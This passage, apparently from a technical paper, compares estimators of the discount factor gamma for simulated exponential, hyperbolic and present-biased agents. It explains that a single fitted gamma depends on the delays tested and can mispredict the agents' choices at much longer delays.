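| Typical error in gamma, no present bias | 0.056 | 0.088 |
| Typical error in gamma, b = 0.70 | 0.083 | 0.109 |
| Average bias in gamma, b = 0.70 | 0.049 | 0.034 |

(The typical error is the root mean squared error, and the bias is given as an absolute value.) Liu and Lin's exponential estimator had the same typical errors as exponential maximum likelihood. Estimating b reduced the bias when the agents were present-biased, but it made the estimates vary more, and the typical error was larger in both cases. So even with a million sequences, the exponential model gave a better estimate of gamma for present-biased agents, although it was the wrong model for them. It still describes those agents poorly. They weighted a reward one step away at only 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so treating the long-run gamma as their whole discount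 function would overestimate how much they care about the next step.

### What a single fitted gamma means

A single gamma fitted to any of these agents is a kind of average over the delays in the data, so its value depends on which delays the data include.

Suppose an observer measures the hyperbolic agent's switching points at delays of 10 and 40 steps, then fits the logarithms of the weights by least squares. The best gamma is 0.959, which roughly describes both choices. At a delay of 100 steps, the observer would then predict that the agent waits only for a reward of at least 66, but it actually waits for anything above 11. For the undiscounted agent with a planning depth of 15, the observer would instead overestimate the agent's patience. If all the tests use delays of 15 steps or less, the best estimate of gamma is 1, and the observer would expect the agent to wait 1,000 steps for a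 slightly larger reward, when it wouldn't wait even 16.

A fitted gamma is more useful if the observer also reports the range of delays it was fitted to and the estimate at each delay. If the estimates agree, the single number is a reasonable summary within that range. Otherwise, the observer can report the whole curve. The best way to predict how an agent will respond to a reward 1,000 steps away is to test the agent with rewards about that far away, since its choices at shorter delays may be a poor guide.
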